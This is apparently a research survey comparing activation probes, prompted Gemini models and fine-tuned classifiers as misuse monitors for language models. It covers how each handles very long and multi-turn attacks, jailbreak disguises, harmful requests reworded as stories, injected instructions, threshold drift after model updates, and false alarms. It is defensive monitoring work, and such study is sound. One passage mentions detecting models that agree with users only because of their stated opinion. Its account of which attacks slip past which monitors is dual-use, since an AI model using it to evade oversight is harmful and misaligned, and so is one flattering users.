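Windowing helps with length but is not better in general. On public classification datasets whose training and test data come from the same source, the plain attention probe had the highest median AUROC, 0.983, and the windowed version had 0.979.

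In the same experiment, the mean linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.81, against about 0.95 for a standard linear classifier from earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute this gap to training settings that suit much larger probes. The linear probe's poor results on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks may therefore be due more to those settings than to linear probes themselves. Bad settings can't explain the failure on very long attacks, because the attention probe had the right settings and failed too.

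Among the prompted models, Flash missed 6.1% of the very long attacks, Pro 13.4% and Flash Lite 55.4%. Flash Lite also flagged almost none of the very long harmless prompts, so it was mostly answering "no" whatever the prompt contained. Using a general language model to read the text is therefore not enough to handle length, though the two larger models managed it. Pro missed more of the short attacks (16.0%), so length does not seem to have hurt it.

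### Attacks that build up over a conversation

Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks, Pro 21%, the selected probe 26% and the mean linear probe 63%. The probes' training data included only 41 such conversations.

Two of the probes missed fewer attacks than Flash, but only by flagging most of the harmless conversations about the same topics. The linear probe with the running average missed 5% of the multi-turn attacks and flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. The probe that used attention in training and the highest-scoring token afterwards missed 3% and flagged 70%.

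Flash has a milder version of the same problem. It flagged 20% of the harmless conversations, against 11% for the selected probe, so part of its lead on attacks comes from being readier to flag anything. One version of the windowed probe, which switches to the highest single token after training, makes this easier to see because it sits so close to Pro:

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
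|---|---|---|
| Prompted Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% |
| Prompted Pro | 20.85% | 13.11% |
| Windowed probe, highest single token in use | 22.01% | 11.48% |
| Selected probe | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Prompted Flash Lite | 27.41% | 14.75% |

That probe missed three more attacks than Pro and flagged one fewer harmless conversation. The selected probe did better than Flash Lite on both measures. So the evidence that multi-turn attacks hurt probes more than prompted models is weak. It comes mostly from the comparison with Flash, which no usable probe in the study matched.

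### Hard negatives and ordinary traffic

The opening question about how attackers got into Equifax is one of the short hard negatives, which cybersecurity experts collected and labelled. They include requests to review code for weaknesses and questions from students on security training sites. Flash Lite flagged 26% of the short hard negatives, Flash flagged 14%, and the selected probe and Pro each flagged 7%.

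The comparison is fair here because each classifier's miss rate on short attacks is known. The selected probe and Flash both missed 8.6% of the short attacks, but the probe flagged about half as many hard negatives as Flash. Pro flagged exactly as many hard negatives as the probe but missed nearly twice as many attacks. The probe therefore did better than both Flash and Pro on short prompts written by experts.

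This is roughly what one would expect if the probe's training data included hard negatives. A developer can use examples to train a probe to distinguish misuse from legitimate use, whereas the prompted models had only their instructions. The small classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained mostly on unsafe prompts did worse than a prompted model on such requests.

The order changes again on ordinary coding requests. The AlphaEvolve probe flagged 0.1% of them, Pro 0.2%, Flash 0.3%, and the selected probe and Flash Lite 0.7%. These differences are smaller than the others, but they matter because harmless requests make up nearly all real traffic. A service with a million harmless coding requests a day would get about 7,000 false alarms from the selected probe and about 2,500 from Flash. The selected probe may do worse partly because the team set its threshold on messages unrelated to code.

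### Jailbreaks and reworded attacks

The team built the set of published jailbreaks by applying known methods of disguising a request to every harmful prompt in the short attack test set. The selected probe and the attention probe each missed 2.4% of these jailbreaks. Flash missed 8.7%, and Pro and Flash Lite each missed 10.6%.

Oddly, the probe caught disguised attacks more often than plain requests of the same sort, of which it missed 8.6%. The disguise itself may raise the probe's score, since it usually adds strange or insistent text, and Wang and colleagues found that probes can respond to phrasing more than to harm. The test can't rule this out, because it has no harmless requests disguised in the same ways. A probe that flagged every oddly written prompt would do very well on this set. The disguises made almost no difference to Flash, which missed 8.6% of the plain attacks and 8.7%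 of the disguised ones.

The reworded attacks reverse the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as an ordinary-sounding story, and the team used another model to check that the reply to the new version was still harmful. Flash and the selected probe each missed 8.6% of the original attacks, but after the rewording Flash missed 21%, Pro 34% and the selected probe 42%. The windowed probe that switches to the highest single token missed 23%, close to Flash.

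I expect a probe to do worse on the reworded prompts. It was trained on a few thousand short, direct requests, and the reworded prompts keep the intent of those requests but drop most of their surface features.

Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The study's "adaptive red teaming" set doesn't test this, because the final version uses only single attempts. The team first let the attacking model revise its attempts after each failure, but found that this worked no better than repeating the first attempt.

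### What the weighted error measures

To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combine the nine error rates using the weights of 50, 2 and 5 described earlier. With two sets of ordinary requests, two of hard negatives and five of attacks, the weights add up to 129. For Flash the weighted average is

(50 × 1.0 + 2 × 33.76 + 5 × 57.54) / 129 = 3.1%,

where 1.0, 33.76 and 57.54 are the sums of its error rates in the three groups. But the study gives Flash an error of 2.04%. All 16 totals in the main results match, to within rounding, a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of 5.

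An appendix repeats the evaluation with a stated weight of 1 for missed attacks, but its totals match a weight of 0.4. In both evaluations, a missed attack counts for 40% of what the formula implies, and the team doesn't explain why. The totals are therefore best treated as a rough guide.

| Classifier | Error as printed, stated weight 5 | Error recalculated with weight 5 | Error as printed, stated weight 1 |
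|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Flash | 2.04% | 3.1% | 1.32% |
| Prompted Pro | 2.21% | 4.2% | 0.94% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 4.2% | 0.96% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 4.2% | 0.88% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 7.3% | 0.94% |
| Prompted Flash Lite | 3.71% | 6.7% | 1.78% |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 12.3% | 1.63% |

Flash comes first in the two columns that give missed attacks more weight, and the selected probe beats all three prompted models in the last column, which uses a weight of 1. The team started with that weight and changed it after seeing very high rates of missed attacks. With a weight of 1, the attention probe ties with Pro at 0.94%, although it misses 92% of the very long attacks at the threshold that this weighting favours. The selected probe's threshold also rises, and it then misses 70% of the reworded attacks. The score can hide such failures on one kind of attack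 because false alarms on ordinary traffic dominate it.

The team writes that one of its windowed probes, the version that switches to the highest single token, outperforms all the language models. But the error it reports for that probe, 2.50%, is higher than Flash's and Pro's.

### How much of the ranking is noise

Four prompts account for about a third of the 0.6-point gap between Flash and the selected probe. Flash flagged six of the 812 very long harmless prompts and the probe flagged ten, and each false alarm adds about 0.05 points to the total.

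Kramár and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals that measure different things for probes and prompted models. A probe's interval shows how much the error would vary if the team trained another 100 probes and again kept the one that did best on validation data. For a prompted model, which the team ran once, the interval shows how much the error could vary with a different sample of test prompts. The probes' intervals leave out this variation from the test sample, so they are too narrow to compare directly with those of the prompted models. The probes' intervals are still wide, and most of the intervals overlap.

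The differences between kinds of probe are firmer. When the team resampled its trained probes, the selected probe beat the mean linear probe every time and the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat the AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time, about what chance would give.

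## Does adding an instruction before reading the activations make a probe more robust?

A developer can add a short instruction after the user's message, such as a request to classify it as malicious or benign, and train a probe on the activation at the end of that instruction. In the published tests, this usually improves the probe's ranking of unfamiliar messages, by up to about 4 AUROC points. Much of the gain doesn't depend on what the instruction asks, and a better pooling method gives a similar gain.

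### How the instruction works without changing the reply

As a language model processes a message, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token in a cache, and uses them to process later tokens. A monitor can add an instruction after the message and reuse this cache, so the model processes only the instruction's tokens and not the whole message again. The probe reads the activation at the last of these tokens. The serving software then deletes the instruction from the cache, and the model starts its reply from the end of the user's message. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) call this a KV-cache fork in *Latent Undertow*, and their added text, or suffix, is about 30 tokens long.

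Adding an instruction should help because a model computes its activations mainly to predict the next token. At the end of the student's Equifax question, the next token begins an answer about a data breach, so the activation holds a lot of information about data breaches. If an instruction then asks for a label, the next token is the label, and information about harm matters more.

Earlier work on detecting false statements supports this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, found, for each of six topics, the direction in Llama 2's activations that runs from the average false statement to the average true one. The average cosine similarity between different topics' directions was 0.46 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Adding a question that asked whether the statement was correct raised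 it to 0.79. With a similar question, probes trained on one topic and tested on the others improved from 66% accuracy to 77%.

### New languages and longer conversations

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested the method at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. After each passage they asked the model whether it contained, say, violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token's activation. They compared this with a last-token probe without the question and with a probe on sparse autoencoder features, using each feature's highest value in the passage.

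They tested two shifts, each on harassment and on violence. In the first, they trained on English passages and tested on other languages. In the second, they trained on single messages and tested on conversations, according to their figure caption, though their main text implies the reverse. They varied the number of training examples and plotted each probe's AUROC on unfamiliar data against its AUROC on familiar data. This distinguishes a probe that performs better on both kinds of data from one that loses less performance under the shift.

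At a given AUROC on familiar data, the prompted probe matched or beat the plain probe on unfamiliar data in all four cases. The sparse-autoencoder probe did worse than the plain probe in two of them. The three methods differed most clearly when the language changed and performed more alike on conversations. The test set for each category has only 522 passages before the split by language or format, so small differences are weak evidence.

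### Which part of the instruction helps

Tillman and Mossing always asked a meaningful question, so their results can't show whether the question's content mattered. David and Fomin tested this with seven suffixes that begin with the same words and have similar lengths. They used 13 public benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Like Fomin, they left each dataset out of training in turn, and they measured how well a linear probe ranked the held-out dataset's malicious prompts above one shared pool of harmless ones.

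The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, compared with the same probe without a suffix.

| What the suffix does | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Asks the model to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Asks for a decision, with no set form of answer | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Asks for a class based on grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
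| Asks for a class based on length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Asks for class A or class B, without defining them | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Asks for malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The malicious/benign suffix improved the ranking in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. A suffix with the undefined labels A and B did about as well. On Llama and Gemma, a statistical test confirmed that the two suffixes differ by less than 2 points. David and Fomin conclude that the improvement comes from the request to classify rather than from the named criterion.

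I think that conclusion is a little too strong. On Llama, asking the model to classify by length made the probe worse, even though it uses the same form of answer as A/B, so asking for a class isn't always enough. On Gemma, the irrelevant fact about the ocean gave 40% as much gain as the malicious/benign suffix. Each average also covers only nine datasets and can hide large changes in opposite directions. Asking Llama to read carefully raised AUROC by almost 9 points on Deepset and lowered it by 19 on Mosscap, the password-extraction set.

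The gains are largest where the plain probe is weak. On Llama, the malicious/benign suffix raised AUROC from 80.9 to 91.1 on HarmBench, but only from 98.3 to 99.6 on AdvBench. Qwen's plain probe averaged 94.2, compared with 89.7 for Llama's, and gained least. This is partly because AUROC can't exceed 100, which leaves strong probes little room to improve.

### A better pooling method does nearly as much

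The probe in that experiment used the activation at a single token. David and Fomin repeated the test with probes that pool over all tokens, as Google's do. The figures below are average AUROCs, in points, over the same nine left-out datasets.

| Model | Single token, no suffix | Single token, malicious/benign suffix | Attention pooling, no suffix | Attention pooling, malicious/benign suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
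| Llama | 89.7 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 95.3 |
| Qwen | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemma | 91.7 | 94.9 | 93.6 | 95.6 |

On Llama, switching to attention pooling without adding any text gained 3.1 points, adding the suffix gained 3.9, and doing both gained 5.6. Similarly, in the 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe with a suffix did about as well as a moving-average probe without one.

For pooling probes, the wording matters even less. Averaged over David and Fomin's 24 combinations of model, layer and pooling method, the malicious/benign suffix added 1.25 points and the fact about the ocean added 0.9. The extra tokens may help simply because they come after the whole message, so their activations can draw on all of it.

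### Naming the criterion helps at strict thresholds

The suffixes differ much more in how many attacks the probe catches when it flags 1% of harmless prompts. These are average true positive rates over the nine datasets:

| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 30.2% | 17.8% |
| Read carefully | 21.8% | 34.8% | 36.3% (eight datasets) |
| A/B | 22.5% | 34.4% | 35.3% |
| Malicious/benign | 50.5% | 34.7% | 42.0% |

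On Llama, the A/B suffix improved the overall ranking of prompts, raising AUROC by 3.6 points, but the probe caught fewer attacks than it did without a suffix because more malicious prompts scored below the highest-scoring harmless ones. Naming the real classes beat A/B on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma, by an average of 28 points on Llama and 7 on Gemma. It made no difference on Qwen. David and Fomin treat the size of the effect as uncertain because the measure is noisy.

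In an earlier experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, David and colleagues found that a neutral suffix raised the true positive rate on left-out datasets from 38.9% to 47.2%. In the table above, by contrast, the neutral instruction to read carefully lowered Llama's rate by 9 points. The two experiments used different wording and datasets, and the earlier one set a separate threshold for each dataset. Developers should therefore test the exact wording on several left-out datasets before assuming that a neutral suffix will help. Tailoring the suffix to one benchmark is also risky. In a preliminary test by David and Fomin, suffixes with benchmark-specific content did worse on other kinds of text.

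### Does the probe detect harm, or just rank better?

The improvement in ranking is a modest gain in robustness. Probes already score close to 1 on familiar data, so a higher score on left-out datasets means a smaller drop. But at a 1% false positive rate, even with the best suffix, Llama's probe missed about half of the unfamiliar attacks, and the probes for the other two models missed more. On Mosscap, the malicious/benign suffix reduced the share of attacks that Qwen's probe caught from 14.9% to 0.5%.

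What the probe has learned is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that probes can learn trigger words and phrasing instead of harm. The A/B suffix works, so the gain in ranking doesn't come from words like "malicious" in the suffix. But the probe can still respond to the phrasing of the user's message, and David and Fomin don't claim that it detects harmfulness.

This is difficult to check because much of their shared pool of harmless prompts comes from ordinary chat and instruction datasets. A probe could rank attack prompts above that pool by responding to their usual style, without detecting harm. A better test would add the suffix to harmless texts that copy the grammar of attacks, which Wang and colleagues used to test plain probes.

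David and Fomin offer some evidence about how the suffix works. On Gemma, the directions that separate malicious from harmless prompts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18 between attack datasets, and classification suffixes raised this to 0.90. The increase resembles what Zhang and colleagues found for true and false statements. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because directions on Llama already transferred well between datasets without a suffix, yet Llama's single-token probe had the largest gain of the three.

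Another possibility is that the suffix draws on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. This would explain why A/B labels work, since the model might separate harmful messages from harmless ones whatever the labels are. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, use this training to detect harmful messages without reading activations, by comparing how likely the model is to begin its reply with a refusal or with an agreement. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method had a mean F1 score of 82.6 over five datasets, almost the same as the 82.9 from asking the model whether the message was harmful. (F1 combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flags that are correct.) On Qwen3-32B, the method scored 78.6, against 85.9 for asking the model.

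David and Fomin suggest using the same suffixes to detect something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. If A/B labels helped there too, the explanation would have to be more general than refusal training. Both authors work at Zenity, so its commercial interest is relevant here too. No other group seems to have repeated the suffix experiment.

### How this differs from asking the model outright

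Suppose the model has processed a question that it should answer "Yes" or "No", and x is the activation at the last layer. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the model's vocabulary layer gives "Yes" the score u_yes·x and "No" the score u_no·x. Comparing the two answers therefore amounts to computing

(u_yes − u_no)·x.

This is a linear probe whose weights come from the model's general training. A prompted probe also computes w·x + b, but it learns w and b from labelled examples. It can use information in x that the model doesn't use in its answer, although it can also learn accidental patterns in the examples, which fixed weights can't do.

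With enough training examples, all of Tillman and Mossing's probes could beat the model's own answers. The advantage was large for detecting wrong answers to obscure factual questions. The prompted probe usually needed the fewest examples. Adding the model's answer to the probe's score gave no improvement over the better of the two. In Zhang and colleagues' work, probes on the prompted activations reached 75% to 79% accuracy, while Llama 2's own answers reached 62%. That comparison puts the model's answers at a disadvantage, because it counted a statement as true whenever "Yes" was more likely than "No", without correcting for any general bias towards one answer.

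Tillman and Mossing also say that their results for asking the model directly are probably too low, since they spent little effort on the wording and didn't let the model reason first. They didn't test a fine-tuned classifier under the same conditions, though they report, as anecdotal evidence, that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model trained on more data matched or slightly beat their best methods. David and Fomin didn't compare their probes with fine-tuned classifiers or with the same models' direct answers, so their results can't show that a prompted probe is the best choice for unfamiliar traffic.

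### The extra computation

Unlike a plain probe, a prompted probe needs some activations that the model wouldn't otherwise compute, and the number depends on where the developer puts the instruction. Suppose a company checks a 1,000-token conversation for ten kinds of harm, using a 30-token instruction for each.

| Method | Extra tokens to process |
|---|---|
| Plain probe | 0 |
| Suffix added to the served model's cache | 300 |
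| Conversation copied into a new prompt, instructions at the end | 1,300 |
| Conversation copied into a new prompt, instructions before and after it | 10,300 |

Tillman and Mossing copied the conversation into a new prompt as plain text, so the model had to process it a second time. Putting an instruction before the passage as well improved the probe only slightly. It also prevented the ten checks from sharing any computation, because the model's activations for the passage depend on everything before it.

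David and colleagues measured how much processing time the cached version adds on Llama-3.1-8B with one Nvidia A100. With one message at a time, a 30-token suffix added less than 4 milliseconds. With 32 messages at once, it added 71 to 135 milliseconds, which was about 35% of the processing time for messages of 75 tokens and 3% for messages of 1,530 tokens. The suffix also needs 3.75 megabytes of extra memory per message.

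## Does a decision threshold chosen before deployment still work on real traffic?

A threshold chosen before deployment often doesn't work on real traffic. Researchers have found thresholds that flag two to fifteen times as many harmless messages as intended, while some of Anthropic's thresholds flagged fewer messages in production than the company had aimed for. In several of these cases, the classifier still ranked harmful messages above harmless ones just as well as before, so moving the threshold would fix the problem. In others, the ranking had got worse, so no threshold would help much.

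### False alarms when one message in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose a service receives a million messages and 100 of them are harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, a monitor flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. The table combines these false positives with the detection rates that McKenzie and colleagues measured for their best probe (43%) and their best prompted model (55%), and repeats the calculation at a false positive rate of 0.05%.

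| False positive rate | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 9,999 | 0.43% |
| 1% | 55 | 9,999 | 0.55% |
| 0.05% | 43 | 500 | 7.9% |
| 0.05% | 55 | 500 | 9.9% |

At a 1% false positive rate, a reviewer would read about 230 flagged messages to find each harmful one with the probe, and about 180 with the prompted model. The 12-point difference in detection hardly matters to that reviewer compared with the false positive rate.

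The rows for 0.05% are optimistic because a stricter threshold also catches fewer harmful messages. But even if the number caught fell to 20, 3.8% of flags would be correct, at least seven times the share at a 1% false positive rate. Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful messages at a 0.05% false positive rate would be wrong in five out of six flags.

Because so few messages are harmful, a small error in placing the threshold can add far more false alarms than there are harmful messages to catch. If the false positive rate drifts from 1% to 15%, the same service gets about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

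### When the model changes and the threshold doesn't

Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model under the probe with a later public version, keeping the prompts and the probe fixed. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

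Raising every score equally doesn't affect AUROC, but even a moderate rise can greatly increase false positives at a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. Shire and Kim had to include the change in spread as well as the change in mean to account for the real data.

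The rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests but in only two of the other nine. Shire and Kim had selected the models for those other nine by a rule fixed before they saw any results. The two groups also differ in the kind of update and in how the model received the prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison which updates are safe.

Across the layers that Shire and Kim examined in the first group, a check based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. Estimating the new rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores of stored harmless prompts, which needs no new labels, caught 91.8% of these cases and raised a false alarm in about a tenth of the others.

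A threshold is easy to reset after a model update. Shire and Kim ran stored or fresh harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which returned the false positive rate in the first group to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. They also cite an anonymous submission with similar findings at a 5% target. In that work, resetting worked only if the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the threshold.

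### Curated prompts and real users

That condition is hard to meet before launch because the developer has no real traffic yet. Tehabsim and colleagues tested using a curated set instead. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions, and then counted how many harmless prompts from real chatbot users in ToxicChat crossed them.

The MTK detector compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. It flagged 11.6% of the real users' prompts on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8%. Each threshold was based on only 200 Dolly prompts, but chance variation in a sample that size would typically shift the rate by about 1.5 points, too little to explain these results.

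A more likely explanation is that the detectors were built using Dolly prompts. Both MTK's harmless examples and the probe's training data include 300 of them. The team excluded those exact prompts when setting the threshold, but the rest of Dolly resembles them, and a probe gives low scores to text that looks like its harmless training examples. A threshold based on those low scores would be too low for other traffic. Developers should therefore avoid setting a threshold on a source that also appears in the training data.

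Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat gave better control of false positives. It also showed that the detectors mostly missed some kinds of jailbreak, which the loose threshold had hidden. In some of these cases, AUROC was high.

Anthropic's thresholds were off in the opposite direction. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set some of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations and reported how much production traffic each system refused.

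| System | How the team set the threshold | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% |
| Two fine-tuned classifiers in sequence | Second classifier, used alone, at 0.1% of WildChat; first one set to flag the vast majority of known attacks | 0.036% |
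| Probe followed by a fine-tuned classifier | No WildChat target given | 0.050% |

Only the top two rows compare a whole system's target with its result, and those systems refused 27% and 62% less than their targets. The third system refused a message only if the message exceeded two thresholds, so its refusal rate should be below 0.1% even on traffic identical to WildChat. The 0.050% figure has no known target, so it can't show drift.

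The team doesn't explain why production traffic triggered fewer refusals. Perhaps people who talk to a free public chatbot test its limits more often than Anthropic's customers do. The refused share includes any real attacks, so the false positive rate is a little lower than that share.

Users benefit from a low refusal rate, but a company that would accept a rate of 0.1% and gets 0.038% has set its threshold higher than it needed to, and a lower one would have caught more attacks. Still, a target set on real users' conversations came within a factor of three of the production rate, at a false positive rate far stricter than the 5% that Tehabsim and colleagues used.

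### From XSTest to OR-Bench

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in one experiment. It tested whether a probe trained on a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant, still works on models derived from it. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to the developer's own chat version and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on reasoning written by DeepSeek's stronger model, R1.

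The training data came from XSTest, which pairs harmless questions that sound alarming with unsafe counterparts. The question about killing a Python process, for example, is matched with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos first tested each probe on types of question left out of its training, then trained on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested on 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench. For comparison, a text-only classifier was trained on sequences of three to five characters.

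| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Characters only | 0.728 | 0.640 | not given | not given |

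The probes' AUROC fell by between 0.09 and 0.24 and the text-only classifier's fell by 0.09, which means both became worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ended only 0.03 ahead of a method that has no access to the model. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. But they flagged at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

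The two right-hand columns use the probe's default threshold, a harm probability of one half. Moving the same probes to the distilled models changed their AUROC on OR-Bench by −0.015 to +0.042. However, they flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29–42%. This matches Shire and Kim's finding that other updates shifted the scores but preserved the ranking.

Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On OR-Bench it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, which scored lower. Some of that drop may be due to overfitting. The probes had trained on all of XSTest, and a probe usually gives unsafe prompts higher scores if it trained on them, so a threshold based on those scores would be too high for new ones. A developer can avoid this by setting the threshold on examples held out of training.

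These probes are small and were trained on 450 examples, and OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so the exact rates won't carry over to a production monitor.

### When no threshold is good enough

Resetting a threshold restores the false positive rate, but it can't make a classifier separate texts that it scores alike. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows this for fine-tuned classifiers that detect injected instructions. The study set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts from one source, applied it to other sources, and compared it with a threshold set on harmless texts from each of those sources.

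ProtectAI's detector scored harmless documents so high that only the maximum threshold, 1.0, kept its false positive rate at 1% on the two sets of indirect injections. At that threshold it missed 98.3% of the attacks in one set and 99.3% in the other. Thresholds from four sources were also tested on one of these sets, and even with the most favourable source the detectors missed 69% to 97% of the attacks.

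A badly placed threshold and a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly can also occur together. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests harmfulness scores computed from a model's internals, with a threshold set using only harmless prompts. When the harmless prompts changed, this threshold caught 3% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, while the best threshold for the new data caught 25%. Resetting the threshold would therefore recover 22 percentage points, and catching the remaining 75% would need a better classifier.

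### How far the best threshold moves

Fomin calculated the best threshold for the Llama-3.1-8B probe on each held-out dataset. It ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Using the default of 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on Deepset, but by less than one on Jayavibhav. Across all the datasets together, the best threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default.

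These numbers exaggerate the drift, because F1 depends on the proportion of texts that are harmful. About 95% of BIPIA is malicious, so a classifier that flagged every text in it would have an F1 of about 0.98, and a threshold near zero will almost always come out best. Nearly half of the whole benchmark is malicious. On real traffic, where almost everything is harmless, a threshold of 0.01 would probably cause many false alarms. Thresholds chosen for a fixed false positive rate avoid this problem, because that rate doesn't depend on the proportion of harmful texts.

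Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data and kept them fixed for tests on unfamiliar data, though their tasks were outside misuse detection. In their benchmark, published on the Alignment Forum, each monitor judges some property of a model's written reasoning. The monitors include probes, a word-frequency classifier and a prompted GPT-5.2 that gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 100.

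Each monitor's score is its true positive rate multiplied by the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged. Guessing gives 0.25, and giving every case the same label gives zero. In one task, the monitor had to detect whether a model had agreed with a user only because the user stated an opinion. A linear probe scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas like those in its training data. On questions about sarcasm, both the probes and the prompted models fell to the level of guessing. AUROC fell less, and the researchers attribute much of the drop in score to thresholds that didn't transfer.

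In another task, an attention probe had an AUROC of 0.6 on unfamiliar data but a score near zero. It had some ability to rank the cases, but the threshold lay so far to one side of its outputs that nearly all the cases got the same label.

Thresholds chosen in advance sometimes worked on unfamiliar data. When the task was to predict whether a model was about to stop reasoning, every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on such data and scored well above guessing. GPT-5.2 did badly on the same task. Half the cases were positive, but it labelled 93% of all cases positive using 0-to-100 scores and a threshold chosen on other data, and at least 97% using yes-or-no verdicts. The team had already reworded the instructions several times to remove this bias.

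### Resetting each kind of classifier

A developer can use recent harmless messages to choose a new threshold for a probe or for a fine-tuned classifier with a numerical output. Many guard models write a verdict as text, but *TWGuard* (2026) gets a numerical score from the probability of the verdict's first token.

| Classifier | What the developer can adjust | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Threshold on its score | Needs resetting after each model update as well |
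| Fine-tuned classifier | Threshold on its score, or on the probability of its verdict | Needs token probabilities if it only writes a verdict |
| Prompted model, comparing the likelihood of two answers | Threshold on the score | Needs token probabilities |
| Prompted model, writing a score from 0 to 100 | Threshold, in coarse steps | Can't reach a strict rate if too many harmless messages share the top score |
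| Prompted model, writing yes or no | Wording of the instructions, or the model itself | Each change gives a new, unpredictable pair of error rates |

Fomin's tests of different instructions showed that rewording the prompt is a poor substitute for a threshold. Whether a developer can use a threshold instead often depends on the model's provider, because comparing likelihoods requires token probabilities and some interfaces return only text.

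Measuring a very low false positive rate takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.05%, about ten of 20,000 harmless messages score above the threshold, and chance alone would move that number by about three in either direction. A probe or fine-tuned classifier scores the messages once, and the developer can then check any threshold against those scores. A prompted language model that answers yes or no has to process all 20,000 messages again each time the prompt changes.

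The developer hardly needs to label the batch if it comes from live traffic, because so little of that traffic is harmful. In the example of a million messages, 100 of them harmful, a threshold that flags the top 500 produces 400 to 500 false alarms, depending on how many harmful messages it catches. The false positive rate is therefore 0.04% to 0.05%. Treating the whole batch as harmless becomes less accurate as harmful messages become more common, and Shire and Kim warn that a threshold set on live traffic will shift whenever the share of harmful messages changes.

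## What does each kind of classifier cost to build and run?

A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B adds about one operation for every eight million that the model performs to process a message. A separate classifier with 8 billion weights adds about 11% to the model's computation, and asking a second copy of the served model to judge each message adds at least 100%. The probe adds so little only because the served model has already computed the activations. A company without access to them has to run another model to produce some, and a probe then takes about as much computation as a small text classifier.

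### Counting operations per token

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activation by a weight and adds up the results. With d numbers per layer, this takes about 2d operations per token for a probe on one layer and about 2Ld for a probe on all L layers. A language model uses each of its N weights roughly once per token, also for one multiplication and one addition, so it needs about 2N operations to read a token.

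Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use these formulas to compare a probe on every layer of Gemma-3-27B with a separate Gemma classifier that has 4 billion weights. They assume that Gemma-3-27B has 46 layers (L) and 4,096 numbers per token (d), so the probe needs about 377,000 operations and the classifier needs 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. But McKenzie and colleagues, who ran Gemma-3-27B, list it with 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per token. With those figures, the probe needs about 667,000 operations, and the classifier still needs about 12,000 times as many.

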